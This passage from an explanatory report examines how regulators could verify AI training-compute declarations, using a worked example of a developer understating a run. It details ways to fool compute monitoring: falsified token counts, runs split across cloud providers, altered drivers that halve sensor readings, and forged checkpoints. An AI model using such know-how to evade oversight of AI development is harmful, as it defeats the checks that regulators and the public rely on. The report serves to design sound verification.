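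The operator also needs protection, because a sensor or gateway could contain hidden spying equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends using simple, open designs that both sides have examined, and dismantling a random sample of the devices to check that nobody has added anything. Keeping the sensors off the internet would make it harder for them to send out secrets. To detect tampering, the verifier could put the sensors in cases that show whether they have been opened, and inspect some of the cases regularly.

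## How can several imperfect records be combined to check a declaration?

A verifier who can't fully trust any single record can still check whether the records agree. To pass this check, a false declaration has to match all of them, including those the developer doesn't control. How much this helps depends on how closely the records agree when everyone is honest, and on how many of them one dishonest party could change.

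### Comparing totals

Erben and colleagues propose checking the "concordance" of several estimates of training compute. The developer reports one estimate based on the hardware and another based on the parameter formula. The regulator compares the two and can add its own estimate based on electricity use. If the figures differ by more than a factor of ten, or don't fit other information the developer has disclosed, Erben and colleagues would treat this as evidence of non-compliance.

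A tenfold limit makes false accusations very unlikely, but it is far too loose to catch the developer in the example, which used 2.1×10^25 FLOP and declares 9.8×10^24. Even if the developer falsified only the hardware estimate and left the parameter estimate alone, the two would differ by a factor of just 2.1, barely more than honest estimates can differ.

A stricter limit would help somewhat. Suppose 95% of honest pairs agree to within a factor of two, and the differences follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A limit of a factor of three would then wrongly flag about one honest developer in 500. That seems a reasonable threshold for asking questions, but the example run would still pass.

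A careful developer would falsify both estimates. If it declares 8.2 trillion training tokens instead of 17.3 trillion, the parameter formula also gives 9.8×10^24, and the two totals agree. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the regulator is comparing figures that the developer supplied.

Comparing inputs is more useful than comparing totals. An honest developer might be unsure of its utilisation, but it knows how many chips it used and for how many days. A reliable record of 60 days therefore contradicts a claim of 38, even though the totals differ by only about a factor of two.

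### Records that other people hold

Cloud providers keep billing and performance data on their customers. A bill for 10,000 connected GPUs over 60 days shows that the developer had access to 14.4 million GPU-hours, and a fast network between that many chips suggests a large training run. At 60% of peak, those hours would allow 3.1×10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues stress that this is only an upper bound, since the customer may have left the chips idle or used them for something else. Data traffic inside the cluster could narrow the estimate, but it would still be an upper bound.

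The bill is good evidence only if the provider has no reason to help the developer lie. When both belong to the same company, the bill is not an independent record. A developer can also split a run across providers. If it rented a third of the GPUs from each of three providers, each would see about 6.9×10^24 FLOP of training, which is below the EU threshold. To find the full 2.1×10^25 FLOP, someone would have to add up all three accounts and know that they belonged to the same customer.

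The EU also can't easily compel providers outside Europe to hand over records, and Erben and colleagues put about 75% of data centres there. They suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their providers for the data as proof of compliance. This would mostly help honest developers, although a refusal might help the regulator decide where to look more closely.

Electricity meters are harder for the developer to influence, at least when a utility company reads them. Suppose the site, including the rest of the server and the cooling, uses 500 watts per GPU when the machines are idle, 1,000 watts when they train at 19% of peak, 1,100 at 30% and 1,200 at 40%. These figures are assumptions for illustration, and the differences between the three training figures are the least certain.

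On these assumptions, the real run uses 17.3 gigawatt-hours (GWh) in 60 days, while a run at 19% would use 14.4 GWh. That difference should be visible on a meter that covers only this cluster. But an error of 100 watts in the expected power would shift the estimated utilisation by about ten percentage points, so the verifier would need an accurate figure for the machines' expected power. On a site with 100,000 busy GPUs, the difference would be less than 2% of the total and would probably be indistinguishable from ordinary fluctuations.

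Chip inventories provide a looser bound. A regulator could keep a map of large clusters and require chip vendors to disclose big sales. If a vendor has sold the developer 25,000 GPUs and the declaration mentions 10,000, the developer has to explain what the other 15,000 were doing. For the largest companies, an inventory is almost no help in checking a single run. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s, which could perform 10^25 operations in less than a day at 40% of peak.

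The finished model also provides evidence of how much compute was used to train it. Scaling laws are observed relationships between training compute and model performance, and Erben and colleagues suggest using them in reverse to estimate compute from benchmark scores. A regulator could do this without seeing any trade secrets. However, better data or algorithms can also raise the scores, so a developer could easily explain away a twofold gap between estimated and declared compute. The method is better suited to spot checks on models that seem far too capable for their declared compute.

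### Accounting for every GPU-hour

The records so far describe one run. Compute accounting covers everything that the chips could have done:

capacity = declared and verified use + idle time + remainder

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a process in which a data centre keeps a register of what its chips did, the verifier checks it, and the data centre then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

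The share of GPU time that a verifier can leave unexplained depends on the size of the fleet. At 60% of peak with 16-bit numbers, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes 4.6 million GPU-hours. That is 32% of the example cluster's capacity over 60 days, so the verifier could leave almost a third of the time unexplained and still rule out a separate run of that size. The same run would take only 0.5% of a year's capacity at a company with 100,000 GPUs. With 8-bit numbers, both percentages halve. The companies most likely to train frontier models would therefore have to account for nearly all their GPU time.

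The tolerance is also small when a declaration is just below a threshold. A developer that declares 9.8×10^24 FLOP would reach 10^25 with only about 100,000 more GPU-hours at 40% of peak, which is 0.7% of the example cluster's capacity. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends a safety margin because small violations of different kinds can add up to a large one.

Counting hours in this way would still miss the false 19%. The developer declares all 60 days as training, so the remainder is zero. To catch the lie, the verifier has to ask how many hours the declared work should have needed:

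GPU-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × best realistic MFU)

If 40% is the best realistic MFU, the declared 9.8×10^24 operations account for 6.8 million GPU-hours. The other 7.6 million, more than half of the total, have no explanation.

An honest developer with slow software would have the same gap, though, and the problem gets worse if the verifier sets the best realistic MFU too high. At 60%, even a truthful declaration of 2.1×10^25 would leave 4.8 million GPU-hours unexplained, which is enough for another run of 10^25. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests estimating what developers can achieve in practice and offering technical help to those who fall short. That might work between a regulator and a small company, but rival states would be less willing to help each other train models faster.

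The same paper describes an alternative that is fairer to slow developers. The verifier estimates the operations from power readings and allows for a fixed amount of recomputation. Suppose the readings in the example indicate 2.1×10^25 operations. Full recomputation would raise the declared 9.8×10^24 to at most 1.3×10^25, leaving about 7.6×10^24 unexplained. Slow software wouldn't cause this gap, because chips perform few operations while waiting. However, the result depends on the conversion from power to operations, which was sometimes far off in the experiments on V100s.

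A verifier can also make the remaining unverified compute less dangerous without reducing it. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting the connections between groups of chips that the operator declares are used for inference. For example, 128 chips could have fast links to each other but an outside link that is just fast enough to send answers to users and too slow to exchange the updates that a large training run needs. At 40% of peak performance, one such group would take more than six years to perform 10^25 operations.

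### Re-running part of the declared work

Compute accounting relies on the declared work being real, which the verifier can check by repeating randomly chosen parts of it. The developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, at regular intervals, and keeps the training program and the data in the order the model saw them. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one and compares the result with the developer's saved copy. Small differences are normal because rounding varies between runs. In some early experiments, these differences were small compared with the signs of cheating.

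With hourly checkpoints, the example run has 1,440 segments. Repeating ten of them would take 100,000 GPU-hours, about 0.7% of the original run, or just over four days on 1,000 GPUs.

To support its false declaration, the developer has to show how the model got from random parameters to its finished state with 8.2 trillion tokens. It could delete about 760 of the 1,440 segments. If it deletes them in one block, only one of the remaining transitions is false, and re-running ten transitions at random has a 1.5% chance of finding it. But the parameters would jump at that point, and a test that takes little compute might detect the jump if it were run on every segment. If the developer spreads the deletions out to avoid a large jump, nearly every transition becomes false, and the first re-run would probably find a false one.

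Other forgeries are harder to rule out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the example of a "training" program that copies in finished parameters hidden in its data. To catch this, the verifier would have to examine the code too. It could also require a random order for the training data, and test whether each checkpoint has memorised the most recent training data. Researchers have tried these defences only in limited experiments, and nobody has shown that they stop every forgery. A fixed random order is also impossible in some reinforcement learning, where the model generates its training data during the run.

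A cryptographic proof could in principle replace the re-run. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince others that a calculation is correct without revealing its inputs, such as the model's parameters. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft on a monitoring system for rival states, proposes checking random samples on isolated computers, with zero-knowledge proofs as a backup if they mature.

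The main obstacle is that producing a proof generally takes far more computation than the calculation itself. If it took 1,000 times as much, proving one hour of the example run would require as much computation as 42 days of training. Even a proof that took little computation would show only that the declared training leads to the declared model, not that the chips did nothing else.

### Where telemetry fits

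*Verifying International Agreements on AI* groups the main methods into six layers. A complete layer would check that declared work is described accurately and allowed, that known clusters did no large undeclared work, and that nobody has hidden a cluster. The table applies the layers to the example.

| Layer | What it could add in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Current chips may not be secure enough, and replacing them would be expensive |
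| Network taps | Data passing between machines, to compare with the declared training | The most revealing links are inside proprietary hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power readings that don't pass through the driver | Readings show the arithmetic only indirectly |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from engineers who know the real utilisation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
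| Interviews with staff | Contradictions between different accounts of the run | Some people lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence that the developer didn't choose to supply | Other countries can't easily check it |

Ordinary driver telemetry doesn't count as a layer. The paper lists coarse workload classification and financial audits among 15 supplementary methods that are too limited or too easy to evade. It also notes that a verifier who trusted the chips' performance counters wouldn't need external sensors to estimate compute. Telemetry signed by the chip would therefore belong to the on-chip layer, while unsigned telemetry is mainly useful for comparison with better evidence.

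A verifier combining several records should count the parties who would have to cooperate to falsify them, rather than the number of readings. One altered driver can falsify the accounting log, utilisation, tensor activity and power readings together, so agreement among the four is hardly stronger evidence than one of them alone. Suppose three checks each have a 50% chance of exposing a false declaration. If they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 87.5%, but if the same driver supplies the data for all three, it may still be close to 50%.

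The staff may be the most useful independent source for exposing the false 19% figure. A training team watches its MFU closely because it affects how long the run takes and what it costs. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Meta listed 529 for Llama 3. Not all of them would know the utilisation, but it would be difficult to hide the true figure from everyone who might talk. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests letting employees see the parts of a declaration that concern their own work and then speak to the verifier in private.

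### The example, record by record

Suppose a verifier obtains every record from the example, and all are genuine. The table compares these records with the declaration of 60 days at 19% and with the alternative lie of 38 days at 30% followed by 22 idle days. The electricity figures use the assumptions given earlier.

| Record | Reading | 60 days at 19% | 38 days at 30%, then idle |
|---|---|---|---|
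| Accounting log, if complete | Programs kept the GPUs busy for 60 days | No conflict | Refuted |
| Time with the driver loaded | 60 days | No conflict | No conflict if the machines stayed on |
| Cloud provider's bill | 14.4 million GPU-hours | No conflict | No conflict, but the developer paid for 22 idle days |
| Electricity | 17.3 GWh | 20% more than expected | 36% more than expected |
| Tensor activity | 2.1×10^25 operations | Refuted | Refuted |
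| Parameter estimate with the true token count | 2.1×10^25 FLOP | 2.1 times the declared total | 2.1 times the declared total |
| Parameter estimate with a false token count | 9.8×10^24 FLOP | No conflict | No conflict |

The accounting log is enough to disprove the claim of a shorter run, but the claim of 19% is consistent with every record of time. Tensor activity disproves the 19% claim, because the discrepancy exceeds the EU's margin of error even after fully allowing for recomputation.

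If the developer had altered the driver to halve the tensor readings, the verifier would have only the electricity records and the parameter estimate. An extra 20% of electricity is suspicious, but the developer could blame inefficient cooling. The parameter estimate depends on the token count as well as the number of parameters. A regulator with access to the model can confirm that it has 200 billion parameters, but the data files don't show how many times the training program read them.

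The verifier might settle the matter by running the developer's own training program on 128 of the GPUs. They would process about 43,000 tokens per second at 40% of peak and about 20,000 at 19%. An honest program would also run somewhat faster in the test, because a small group loses less time to communication than 10,000 GPUs do. But if the result were near 43,000, the developer would still have to explain why the full cluster lost more than half of its speed. The developer could hand over a deliberately slow version of the program, unless it had to send the verifier a hash of the real one during the training run.

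The developer could also accept the calculated total but claim that only 9.8×10^24 operations went into the model and the rest went into failed experiments, which the EU total leaves out. None of the records in the table can disprove this. To check it, the verifier would need dated checkpoints and re-runs, or information from somebody who worked on the project.

*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* notes that either cheating or a technical fault can cause a mismatch, and that both sides should agree beforehand on how to find out which it was. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists possible steps, which escalate from asking for clarification to focused investigations, more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary pause of the cluster or partial penalties. For an unexplained 20% gap in the electricity figures, requesting the cluster's own meter readings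 would be a proportionate first step.

### What each check requires

The EU's regulator already has the power to request documents. It could ask a developer for both compute estimates and their inputs, energy data for the cluster, driver and scheduler logs, and any cloud bills. For future runs, it could also ask developers to record tensor activity and send hashes of their logs and checkpoints during training. Erben and colleagues consider comparing the two estimates highly feasible. The parameter and token counts would be the most sensitive information requested.

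A verifier with a right to inspect could count chips, read the meters, run the speed test, interview staff and repeat training segments. Scher and Thiergart think that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. But inspection would expose much more confidential information, because repeating a segment requires the training program, the data and the model. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes doing this work in a "trusted cluster", which both sides would first have to build. The verifier would supply and operate the computers, and the developer would control everything that leaves the room, so that little more than a pass or fail gets out.

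Signed usage records, permanent current sensors and network taps all require new hardware. A tap would reveal more than a signed total, which would reveal little, because the tap has access to the data itself. Scher and Thiergart expect most technical methods to need years of research and development. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* aims for a faster route using parts already on sale, at less than 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware and ideally less than 1%. If an H100 costs $30,000, 1% is $300 per GPU, or $3 million for the example cluster.
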